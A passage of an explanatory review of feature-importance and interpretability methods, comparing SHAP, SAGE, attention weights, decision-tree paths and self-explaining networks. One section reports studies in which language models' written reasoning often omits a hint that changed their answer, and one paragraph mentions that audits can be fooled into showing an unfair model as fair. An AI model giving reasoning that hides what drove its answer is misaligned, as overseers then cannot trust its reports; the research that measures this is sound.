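To compare the methods, Covert and colleagues trained models on several thousand subsets of features from each of five datasets. They measured how well a subset's total score correlated with the performance of the model trained on it. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets, but it never beat permutation importance by more than about 0.003. Retraining without one feature did far worse when there were many features, with a correlation of −0.45 on handwritten digits, because removing a single pixel hardly affects a retrained model. The experiment is good evidence against using retraining without one feature for images, but only weak evidence for preferring SAGE to permutation importance.

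### A four-row example

Averaging the absolute values of a feature's SHAP scores over many instances is a common shortcut, but it can rank features differently from SAGE. Suppose a model predicts delivery times in minutes from whether it is raining and whether it is rush hour. Each condition actually adds 4 minutes, but the model adds 6 for rain. The four rows below are equally common.

| Rain | Rush hour | Actual time | Predicted time | SHAP: rain | SHAP: rush hour | Loss score: rain | Loss score: rush hour |
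|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 16 | 15 | −3 | −2 | 9 | 6 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 19 | −3 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 21 | 3 | −2 | −3 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 24 | 25 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 |

The loss scores are local Shapley values for the reduction in squared error. In the first row, the model's average prediction with neither feature known is 20, which gives an error of (16 − 20)² = 16. Knowing only that it is dry changes the prediction to 17 and the error to 1. Knowing only that it isn't rush hour gives 18 and an error of 4, and knowing both gives 15 and an error of 1. Rain cuts the error by 15 if added first and by 3 if added second, so its score is the average, 9.

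The mean absolute SHAP scores are 3 for rain and 2 for rush hour, but the SAGE scores, which are the averages of the loss scores, are 3 for rain and 4 for rush hour. Rain changes the predictions more, but some of those changes make them worse. The SHAP averages are therefore the right measure for checking how strongly each condition affects the predictions, and the SAGE scores are the right measure for deciding which data feed is worth paying for.

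The other two methods give different results again. Permutation importance is 12 for rain and 8 for rush hour, because the model gives rain too much weight, so wrong weather data increases its error especially sharply. Retraining gives both features an importance of 3, because a new model with either feature alone can achieve a mean squared error of 4, compared with the original model's 1.

Loss scores can also be negative, when a feature makes the model's predictions worse, and this helps to find faults. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month column in a bank's marketing data by one, its SAGE score fell sharply. An average of absolute SHAP scores can never be negative, so it cannot show that a feature is making predictions worse.

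### Averages that hide a feature

Researchers often discard features whose average absolute SHAP score is close to zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is unsafe with marginal replacement. Its example uses data arranged in a ring, but three equally common rows are enough to show the problem.

| A | B | In the data? | Output | SHAP score of A |
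|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | −3 | −5/3 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 2 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 0 | No | 0 | −1/3 |

The first two rows differ only in A and have different outputs, so the model depends on A. But A scores zero on every row, because marginal replacement also uses the three combinations missing from the data, and their outputs cancel the effect of A.

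Shuffling each column separately before computing the scores fixes this, because the average then includes the missing combinations of feature values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature can safely be removed if it scores zero on all the shuffled data, and they extend the result to small scores and to KernelSHAP. A misleading score of exactly zero is unlikely to arise by accident, but a developer could arrange one. The paper cites earlier work that made an unfair model look fair by using the model's outputs on inputs outside the data.

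### Choosing a model's inputs

Global selection is the older task of choosing which inputs a model should have. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) defines the best subset as the one that gives the trained model the highest accuracy for a particular learning algorithm and dataset. Extra inputs can make a model less accurate. On one artificial problem, a decision tree's error rate fell from 24.3% to 11.1% when the algorithm received only the three features that mattered.

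They also distinguish two degrees of relevance, which John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, had introduced earlier. This is a statistical sense of "relevant", unrelated to abductive explanations. A feature Xᵢ is strongly relevant if, for some values that occur with positive probability,

P(Y | Xᵢ and all other features) ≠ P(Y | all other features)

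It is weakly relevant if this condition fails for the full set of other features but holds for some subset of them. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

Their example has five yes-or-no features. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, X₅ is always the opposite of X₃, and the outcome is "yes" exactly when X₁ and X₂ differ. Suppose a model computes the outcome from X₁ and X₂. The table gives each feature's importance in percentage points of accuracy. The SAGE values use conditional replacement.

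| Feature | Relevance | Permutation | Retraining | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Strong | 50 | 50 | 33.3 |
| X₂ | Weak | 50 | 0 | 8.3 |
| X₄ | Weak | 0 | 0 | 8.3 |
| X₃, X₅ | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X₂ is informative but dispensable, because X₄ carries the same information. Dropping both because their retraining scores are zero would reduce the accuracy from 100% to 50%. SAGE shows that both carry information, but it does so by crediting X₄, which this model never uses. Under marginal replacement, which SAGE uses in practice, X₁ and X₂ get 25 points each and X₄ gets none.

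Duplicate features also mean that feature selection can have two different goals. *Random Subspace with Trees for Feature Selection Under Memory Constraints* (2017) distinguishes finding all relevant features, here X₁, X₂ and X₄, from finding a smallest set that loses no information, here X₁ with either X₂ or X₄. A biologist looking for every gene linked to a disease needs all the relevant features. A smallest set is enough for an engineer who wants a model with few inputs.

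A strongly relevant feature may not belong in the best subset. Kohavi and John describe an outcome that is "yes" if X₁ and X₂ are both true or X₃ is true. All three features are strongly relevant, but if the model can only be a single "and" rule, the best rule uses X₃ alone and is 87.5% accurate. A small sufficient set can also be useless. An algorithm that looks for the fewest features that determine every diagnosis in the training data may pick the patient's social security number, which doesn't help diagnose new patients.

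A subset of features can also be global, meaning that it determines the model's prediction for every possible input. The earlier loan model approves anyone with a house or with both a job and savings. The subset {house} explains the approval of an applicant who has a house, but the global subset needs all three features. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that finding the smallest sufficient subset is computationally harder locally than globally for decision trees and neural networks, but easier locally for linear models. In the global task, a feature can be left out exactly when changing it alone never changes any prediction, so an algorithm can check the features one by one instead of comparing subsets.

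### Important overall, unimportant here

A global ranking is a poor guide to a single prediction, even for a linear model. A linear model's SHAP scores depend on how far each feature is from its average, as in the earlier salary example, so a feature at its average scores zero however large its weight. In a simulation by Koenen and Wright, the formula for the outcome includes X₂, which has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and X₄, which is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. Both have a weight of 1. If a model learns the formula exactly, the SAGE scores for squared error are 1 for X₂ and 0.24 for X₄. But for an instance with X₂ = 2.1 and X₄ = 1, the SHAP scores are 0.1 and 0.6, so the order is reversed.

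A rare feature can have a low global score even when it strongly affects individual predictions. If a fraud warning adds 10 to a risk score but appears in only one case in a thousand, its mean absolute SHAP score is about 0.02. For a customer who has the warning, its SHAP score is almost 10.

### Importance without association

A feature can matter to a model although it has no association with the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with a signal z, which is 1 or −1, and independent noise η:

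x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η, y = z

The model f = x₁ − x₂ removes the noise and is always right. But x₂ alone contains no information about y, so a model that had only x₂ could do no better than guess. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model must adjust the reading for the patient's age.

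If the noise is also 1 or −1 equally often, permutation importance for squared error is 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. SAGE with conditional replacement gives ¾ and ¼. For a more general version of the problem, Wilming and colleagues prove that the suppressor's permutation importance is above zero whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. x₂ is strongly relevant by Kohavi and John's definition, because it changes the probability of y once x₁ is known.

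Haufe and colleagues propose that an attribution method should give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance all fail to meet this condition. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such methods are not reliable for making scientific discoveries, choosing interventions or checking a model's quality.

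The objection is sound for discovery and interventions, since a researcher who took age's high score as evidence that the disease depends on age would be wrong. But the condition is too strict for questions about the model itself. Entering the wrong ages would ruin the predictions, so an explanation that gave age a score of zero would hide the model's dependence on it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also distinguishes a feature's importance to the model from its statistical relation to the outcome.

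The difference matters for protected attributes such as age. In the example, f equals z, so the model's output is independent of x₂ even though x₂ has a large weight. If an auditor saw that weight and ordered x₂ removed, the remaining model would use only x₁, and its predictions would vary with the noise. In the medical case, removing age could make older patients look ill because of readings that are normal for their age.

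One method that meets the condition computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. The covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but it measures association, so it cannot show that the model needs x₂.

### Groups of cases and summaries

Some explanations cover more than one case but less than the whole dataset. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) adds a "semi-local" level for them, and Molnar's *Methods Overview* calls global methods applied to part of the data "group-wise" or "regional". Value functions handle these explanations easily because the loss can be averaged over a group of any size, from a single case for a local explanation to the full dataset for a global one.

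The choice of group can change the scores. In the delivery example, rain scores 9 and rush hour 6 on the two rows where both conditions hold or neither does. On the other two rows, rain scores −3 and rush hour 2. The global scores of 3 and 4 describe neither group well.

Summaries of local explanations are harder to classify as local or global. SAGE scores divide up the model's total reduction in loss, which is 7 in the example. The mean absolute SHAP scores add up to 5 minutes, but the predictions differ from their average by only 3 minutes on average, so these scores don't divide up any obvious global quantity. They are still global in Danilevsky and colleagues' sense, because they describe the model's behaviour over many inputs rather than one prediction. Škrlj and colleagues obtain global scores from one network in two ways, by averaging its attention weights over many instances and by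 reading scores directly from the trained parameters, which requires no instances.

In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) classifies a method as global if and only if it includes a step that fits parameters by minimising an objective on a sample, and as local otherwise. Global methods typically need a representative sample, whereas local methods can work on a single input. Under this definition, explanations of groups count as local, and so does any average of local scores, because averaging does not fit any parameters.

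LIME is a difficult case for this criterion. It fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the instance, and Søgaard lists linear approximation as an example of a fitting step. Read literally, the definition makes LIME global, yet Søgaard classifies it as local. The definition could be repaired by requiring the sample to represent the data as a whole, since LIME's copies represent only the area around one instance.

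Some classifications remain odd after the repair. Permutation importance would still be local, because it only shuffles a column and measures the loss, while retraining without a feature would be global. L2X would be global because its selector learns from a dataset, although it returns a subset for one input. Without the repair, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP would fall into different categories because only KernelSHAP fits a regression, even though both can compute Shapley values for the same prediction.

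Søgaard's criterion is more useful for tracing errors than for describing what an explanation is about. Søgaard argues that only global methods can be unfaithful, because only they fit something that might fit badly. But LIME's formula can also fit badly, so the argument applies to every method with a fitting step. For a selector such as L2X, the user should check whether the training data included cases like the one being explained, which isn't necessary for occlusion.

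## Post-hoc and self-explaining methods

A bank that has to give reasons for its decisions can use a model that people can read, or it can train any model and work out the reasons afterwards. Danilevsky and colleagues call a method self-explaining if it generates the explanation at the same time as the prediction, using information the model produces in making that prediction, and post-hoc if it needs an additional operation after the prediction. They give decision trees and attention as examples of self-explaining methods, and LIME as an example of a post-hoc method. Other writers call self-explaining methods "intrinsic", "inherently interpretable" or "in-built".

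### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that are readable by design, partly because they would lose little accuracy. Rudin reports that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped much more, because it let the team correct faults in the data.

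Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. Three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS does. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each defendant. If 1% of entries contain a typing error and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one error.

The other part of the argument is that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the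 data, so COMPAS may use only those.

This argument works against methods that imitate the model, such as LIME, but it doesn't cover every post-hoc method. An abductive explanation answers a narrow question about a model and can be exactly right without reproducing the rest of the model, as with the six features that guarantee the prediction "reptile" for the pit viper. Rudin also objects that correct explanations can leave out too much. For example, a heat map can highlight nearly the same parts of a photograph of a dog as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute".

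### The case for explaining models as they are

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, give practical reasons for using post-hoc methods. These methods work on a finished model, so they cannot reduce its accuracy, and they can explain a mistake after it has caused harm, which legal proceedings may require. Designing a readable neural network is difficult and often has to be done again for each task, so companies rarely do it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that people also explain their decisions without revealing how their brains reached them, and that such explanations can still be useful.

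Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data, so these reasons don't refute it. A lender with 20 columns of data can probably use a readable model, but a company that needs a language model to read customer letters has no readable alternative that works as well.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, argue that proponents of both post-hoc and self-explaining methods have taken faithfulness for granted. Among self-explaining methods, they point to neural module networks, which answer a question with a chain of small networks, one to find the relevant items, one to filter them and one to pick the largest number. The chain is readable, but each network is a black box and may not do what its name suggests. Among post-hoc methods, researchers have repeatedly proposed importance measures that others then showed to be unfaithful.

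The paper's criticism of both post-hoc and self-explaining methods is fair, although some of its evidence is narrower than it implies. The paper cites the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a sign that faithful post-hoc importance scores may be impossible, but the theorem only limits what can be inferred from certain scores about the effect of changing a feature.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The first, "agreement", requires the scores to predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a tolerance ξ. If a score implies that removing a word lowers the output by 0.2, the actual drop must be within ξ of 0.2. The second, "validity", requires the model to have been trained on inputs altered in the same way, so that changes in its output aren't merely a result of the input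 being unfamiliar.

### Decision trees

The path that an instance takes through a decision tree explains the prediction. Suppose a bank's tree first checks whether an applicant owns a house and approves everyone who does. It approves the others only if they have savings. An applicant with savings but no house follows the path "no house, savings". Savings alone guarantee approval, so the only abductive explanation is {savings}. The path accurately describes how the tree reached its prediction, but a reader might think that not owning a house helped.

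Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) that a path through a decision tree can be longer than necessary as an explanation by any amount. Their model puts yes-or-no features in pairs and outputs 1 if both features in at least one pair are 1. With four features, the rule is "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄". Standard software learns a tree that tests all four features for the instance (1, 0, 1, 1), although x₃ and x₄ are enough to determine the output. With more pairs, a path can include every feature while the minimal reason still has two. Pruning doesn't help, because every branch of the tree is needed for some input.

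The path can also leave out a reason for the decision. Suppose a tree approves homeowners who have a job, and approves non-homeowners who have both savings and a guarantor. An applicant with all four follows the path "house, job". Having a job, savings and a guarantor also guarantees approval, whether or not the applicant owns a house, but no path in the tree contains all three conditions. Izza and colleagues give an abstract version of this example.

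They also measured the problem in trees that two programs, IAI and ITI, learned from public datasets.

| Average over datasets | IAI (at most six levels) | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with at least one unnecessary condition | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of all possible inputs that follow such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Time to remove the unnecessary conditions from a tree | 0.06 seconds | 0.29 seconds |

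The second row counts every possible combination of values, so the share of real cases may differ. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found unnecessary conditions even in provably optimal trees and textbook examples. They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations.

That condition matters because a path shows exactly which tests the model ran, which a minimal reason doesn't. But finding a minimal reason requires an additional procedure, even for a tree. A tree's size is a separate problem, and Lipton argues that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

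### Additive models

An additive model applies a separate function to each feature and adds the results:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

A linear model is the simplest case. Rudin mentions additivity as one of the constraints that can make a model readable, since each function can be drawn as a curve. With a fixed baseline b, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ)

Occlusion, Shapley values and, if the curves are smooth, Integrated Gradients all give this result, because the amount a feature adds never depends on the other features. If the baseline is an average over data with marginal replacement, the average of fᵢ replaces fᵢ(bᵢ).

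For example, suppose a model of monthly rents starts from £500, adds £300 for a flat's size and subtracts £100 for its distance from the centre, which gives £700. Across all flats, size adds £200 on average and distance subtracts £50. Each score is the flat's own term minus the average term, so the scores are +£100 for size and −£50 for distance. They add up to £50, the difference between this flat's prediction of £700 and the average prediction of £650. The raw terms, +£300 and −£100, are not enough by themselves, because adding £50 to every flat's size term and subtracting £50 from its distance term would change both terms without changing any prediction.

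An additive model's terms are no longer exact attributions if the value function uses conditional replacement and the features are correlated, because knowing one feature changes the expected terms of the others. If a term depends on two features together, some rule must divide it between them. Many additive models also convert the sum of their terms into a probability. For example, if two features each add 2 to log-odds that start at 0, the probability rises from 50% to 98%. The terms divide the log-odds exactly, but the first feature added raises the probability by 38 percentage points and the second by only 10.

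Even exact attributions don't directly give a minimal reason for a decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 5 points and gives 4 points for a job and 3 for savings. If the baseline applicant has a job but no savings, then for someone with both, the job gets an attribution of 0 and the savings get 3, even though approval requires both. This happens because an attribution compares each term with its baseline value, while guaranteeing approval depends on how low each term could fall.

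### Attention weights

Attention became popular as an explanation for recurrent networks, which read a text in order and compute a list of numbers hₜ, called a hidden state, for the word at each position t. The attention layer gives each position a weight αₜ, where the weights add up to 1, and the network predicts from the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ. A large αₜ does not necessarily mean that word t was important, although it can look that way.

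Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the attention weights with gradient scores. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 for a simpler network that processes each word separately.

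"Attention Is Not Explanation" also reports tests that changed only the attention weights and kept the hidden states fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. A search for the most different weights that would keep the output within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering) found, for many inputs, weights that were almost as different as possible. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Positive diagnoses of diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in the patient's record are strong evidence.

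This probably happens because a recurrent network's hidden states mix information from many words. If the network has spread the effect of "waste" across the whole review, every state indicates a negative rating, and so does any weighted average of them. The weight on a position then does not measure how much the word at that position contributed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the altered weights. The network learned its attention layer together with its other parts, but the altered weights were chosen separately for each input rather than produced by a trained model. They also argue that attention can be an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

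They proposed several tests of their own on classification tasks. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones hardly mattered for two news datasets (the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so those datasets cannot show whether attention explains anything. For diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained complete alternative models to minimise

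difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

This produced models with similar predictions and clearly different attention weights, though the weights differed less than when Jain and Wallace changed them separately for each input. In the final experiment, a simple network that sees each word without its context was given the attention weights. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
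|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly carry information about which words are useful for the task. This does not show that the original network relied on those words, because a word can be useful to one model and unnecessary to another. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation wanted, plausible or faithful, and they advise caution to anyone using attention to find the one faithful explanation.

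Later work suggests that the result depends more on the task than it first appeared. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that the method of training alternative models failed to produce different attention for question answering or sentence inference. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that the early studies mostly tested classifiers, not models that generate text.

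Modern language models are transformers, which apply attention in many layers, so the weights of one layer say even less about the input words. According to Sarpong and Commey, two methods have become standard for them. One extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. The other, attention rollout, multiplies the attention tables of all the layers:

rollout = product over layers of (A + I)/2

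Here A contains the attention weights of one layer, and I represents the direct connection that carries each position's state forward unchanged. Suppose that in both layers of a two-layer model, the first position attends only to the second word, and the second position attends only to itself. The final layer's weights attribute 100% of the first position's state to the second word, but rollout attributes only 75% to it, because the direct connection carries part of the first word forward in each layer.

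*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) treats the weights of a model's many attention heads (parallel attention units) as raw data. The method removes words from some inputs, measures the effects, and learns how much to rely on each head to predict them. It performs about as well as methods that remove words many times for every explanation, and is much faster. Attention is therefore useful evidence about importance once it has been calibrated against the effects of removing words, but this calibration is an extra step of the kind that defines a post-hoc method.

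Surveys disagree about whether attention is self-explaining or post-hoc. Danilevsky and colleagues call it self-explaining, while *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) places the visualisation of attention weights mainly among post-hoc methods. The model uses the weights to make its prediction, but the claim that they measure the importance of words is an interpretation someone adds afterwards.

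### Gradients

Danilevsky and colleagues' summary table lists first-derivative saliency, which uses the gradient as a score, under both local post-hoc and local self-explaining methods. The table sorts papers by their main category and then lists the operations they use, so the double listing is not necessarily a mistake, since a paper about a self-explaining model may also use gradients.

Under their definitions, whether the gradient is post-hoc or self-explaining depends on the model. A neural network makes its prediction in a forward pass, from input to output. Computing the gradient takes a backward pass, which the prediction doesn't need, so the gradient is post-hoc. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, which anyone can read without computing anything, so it is self-explaining.

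### Networks trained to explain themselves

Some networks are trained in ways that prepare them for explanation, although they are not readable themselves. The 2024 paper by Madsen and colleagues describes several approaches. One is to train a model on inputs with parts missing, so that removing features is a fair test of an explanation. Researchers have done this with general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing the models' design. Another approach is to train a selector and a predictor together, but this can lead the selector to encode the answer in its choice of features.

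In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), Bassan, Eliav and Gur train a single network to output both a prediction and a sufficient subset. The network gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features above a threshold form the subset S. It then runs a second time with the features outside S masked. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × error on the masked input + ξ × size of S

The middle term compares the second prediction with the network's first prediction, not with the true label, so it rewards subsets that preserve the first prediction even when it was wrong. The masked features can take fixed values, random values, or values chosen within a small range to change the prediction as much as possible. Bassan and colleagues report that their networks produced small, faithful subsets much faster than post-hoc methods, with comparable accuracy.

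Unlike abductive explanations, these subsets are not proven sufficient. Training makes sufficiency likely, but a user who needs to be sure about a particular prediction still has to check the subset. The network also learns from its own masked inputs, so if masked features are replaced with fixed values, it could in principle learn to recognise an answer from which features are masked.

### Reasons written by a language model

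A language model can explain its predictions in words. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, count text that a model generates during its prediction as an in-built explanation, even though the process that generates it is opaque. Madsen and colleagues (2024) see some promise in such explanations, because the same weights produce the answer and the explanation. But the people who judge explanations during training don't know how the model reached its answer, so training can make explanations more convincing without making them more faithful.

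Researchers can measure the gap by giving the model a reason that they control. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Similarly, Llama 3 usually left out the deciding instruction in Puli and colleagues' test.

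These figures apply to particular models and kinds of hint, so a rate from 2025 may not hold for a newer model or a different task. A model that mentions the hint may still misreport the rest of its reasoning, so the test is better at catching unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every such test is indirect and relies on its own assumptions, and that conclusions about faithfulness can differ between tasks and models.

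### Whether "post-hoc" has one meaning

Søgaard objects that "post-hoc" means after the prediction for a local method but after training for a global one. In Søgaard's view, a classification that uses both the local/global and the post-hoc/self-explaining distinctions is therefore inconsistent. Probing classifiers, which are small models that test what information a network's internal states contain, are a borderline case. Researchers usually train them on a finished network, but could also train them during the last round of the network's own training, in which case it is unclear whether they count as post-hoc.

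A stricter definition can resolve most of these problems. An explanation is self-explaining if it consists only of things that the model contains or computes in order to make its predictions, and post-hoc if it needs anything more. This definition doesn't depend on when the explanation is produced, so it is the same for a single prediction and for a whole model. The probing classifier is post-hoc no matter when it is trained, because the network doesn't use it to predict. A decision tree's path is self-explaining, but a minimal reason extracted from that path is post-hoc, because the tree doesn't compute it to make the prediction.

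Under the strict definition, reasons that a language model writes after its answer are post-hoc, even though the same model wrote the answer. Reasoning that it writes beforehand is part of the computation that leads to the answer. Bassan and colleagues' networks are harder to classify because they output a subset of features together with the prediction, but the prediction doesn't depend on that subset. The subset is therefore post-hoc under the strict definition, but probably self-explaining under Danilevsky and colleagues' definition.

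Many people use "self-explaining" to suggest that an explanation is faithful, but the strict definition does not guarantee this. A model can write out its reasoning before its answer and still omit the hint that determined the answer, while a solver can prove an abductive explanation correct after the model has made its prediction.

Søgaard would drop the distinction between post-hoc and self-explaining methods and instead classify methods by whether they use a backward pass through the network. This criterion is easy to apply to gradients, but it groups attention weights with LIME, even though the model uses its attention weights to make the prediction and LIME fits its formula afterwards.

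## The four categories and where existing tools fall

Combining the local/global and post-hoc/self-explaining distinctions gives four categories. Danilevsky and colleagues sorted 50 papers on language-processing models, published over seven years at the field's main conferences, into these categories. They put each paper in the one category that fitted it best, even if it also used methods from another. At least two reviewers read each paper.

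| Category | Papers | Most common technique |
|---|---|---|
| Local self-explaining | 35 | Feature importance (22) |
| Local post-hoc | 11 | Feature importance (5) |
| Global post-hoc | 3 | Feature importance (2) |
| Global self-explaining | 1 | Learning readable rules (1) |

The lean towards local explanations comes partly from the survey's focus on explanations that justify predictions. Danilevsky and colleagues suggest that it also arises because researchers seldom present models that are readable as a whole, such as decision trees and lists of rules, as work on explanation. A survey of explanation papers therefore misses most of these models, and the count of one is poor evidence of how often people use them.

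The high count for self-explaining methods depends heavily on classifying attention as self-explaining. The 22 papers on feature importance in that category use attention, gradients and similar signals, all of which some researchers would call post-hoc. Reclassifying all 22 would leave 13 local self-explaining papers and 33 local post-hoc ones. Recent surveys of other areas report mostly post-hoc methods. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for large language models, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) does for models that analyze images of tissue.

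### Eight cells for existing tools

Each of the four categories can contain attributions and selections, which makes eight cells. The table places each tool by its usual output.

| Category | Attribution | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Local post-hoc | LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Anchors, abductive explanations, Sufficient Input Subsets, L2X |
| Local self-explaining | Attention weights, an additive model's terms | Rationale models, INVASE, a path through a decision tree |
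| Global post-hoc | Permutation importance, SAGE | Boruta |
| Global self-explaining | An additive model's curves | Lasso, the features that a decision tree tests |

Integrated Gradients, occlusion, permutation importance and SAGE are easy to place. So are abductive explanations, because a solver has to find them after the prediction. The placement of most other tools needs justification.

LIME picks K features before it scores them, so its output is a subset as well as a ranking. It belongs under attribution because it never tests whether those K features are sufficient.

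*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) lists SHAP as both local and global because users can combine its scores across a dataset. But Søgaard points out that users can do this with any local method. By that reasoning, every local method would also be global. It is clearer to treat the combined scores as a separate, global explanation.

Anchors start from one instance but return a rule that also covers others, so they lie between local and global. Surveys also disagree about their form. Molnar's *Methods Overview* puts them between methods that score all the features and methods that vary a single feature. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) groups them with counterfactuals and prototypes as "example-based", which fits poorly because an anchor consists of conditions, not examples.

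L2X and INVASE both train a selector and a predictor, but they belong in different categories because they explain different models. L2X is post-hoc because it learns from the outputs of a finished model. INVASE learns from the true labels, and its predictor uses only the selected features. If users receive that predictor's output, the selection is part of making the prediction, as in a rationale model. If a bank runs INVASE on its records but uses another model to decide on loans, the selection explains the records, not the bank's decisions.

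Attention weights have the least secure placing in the table, since surveys disagree about whether they are self-explaining.

A decision tree can provide explanations in three cells. The features that the whole tree tests are a global selection, the features on the path for one instance are a local selection, and a minimal reason extracted from that path is a post-hoc explanation. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, observes that a very large tree can be unreadable as a whole even when a single classification is easy to trace.

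Subtracting the average from a term in an additive model turns the term into a Shapley value, which, as *Methods Overview* notes, people usually regard as the output of a post-hoc method. The model doesn't compute that average itself, so under a strict definition the subtraction changes the explanation from self-explaining to post-hoc.

Lasso is linear regression with a penalty that pushes some weights to exactly zero. It performs feature selection in the older sense of choosing a model's inputs. The features it keeps also form a sufficient subset for every prediction, because the fitted model doesn't use the others.

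Boruta adds a shuffled copy of every column to the data, trains a random forest on the originals and the copies, and keeps the features whose importance reliably exceeds that of the best copy. It is designed to find every informative feature, including duplicates, so its result is usually not minimal. Its place in the post-hoc row is doubtful because it trains its own forest, so its result describes the data better than it describes any model already in use.

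### The sparse cells

No tool in the table clearly selects features to explain an existing model as a whole. The same gap appears among the 26 methods that Covert and colleagues classify in *Explaining by Removing*. With variants counted separately, the list has 29 entries: 13 local attributions, 8 local selections, 8 global attributions and no global selections.

One reason is that people don't generally regard the older task of choosing a model's inputs as explanation. Another is that a strict global selection is often uninformative. It has to include every feature that ever changes a prediction, and for a large model this may be nearly all of them. A useful version would have to allow some error, for example by finding the fewest features that keep a model's outputs within 1% of the original on 95% of cases.

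Few attribution methods are local and self-explaining, but for a different reason. Unless a model is additive, it can predict without dividing its output among its inputs. Selection is easier to build in, since a designer can withhold the unselected features from the predictor.

### Explanations outside the grid

Thirteen of the 50 papers in Danilevsky and colleagues' survey use techniques whose main output is neither scores nor subsets of features. Seven learn rules, trees or programs, three show steps of the derivation, and three present similar examples. All thirteen still fit the four categories, because the categories are defined by an explanation's scope and origin, not its form.

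Example-based explanations point to training cases instead of features. Here too, a method can score every training case or show the user only a few.

Counterfactual explanations fit only in part. The features that one changes form a subset, but a selection has no place for their new values.

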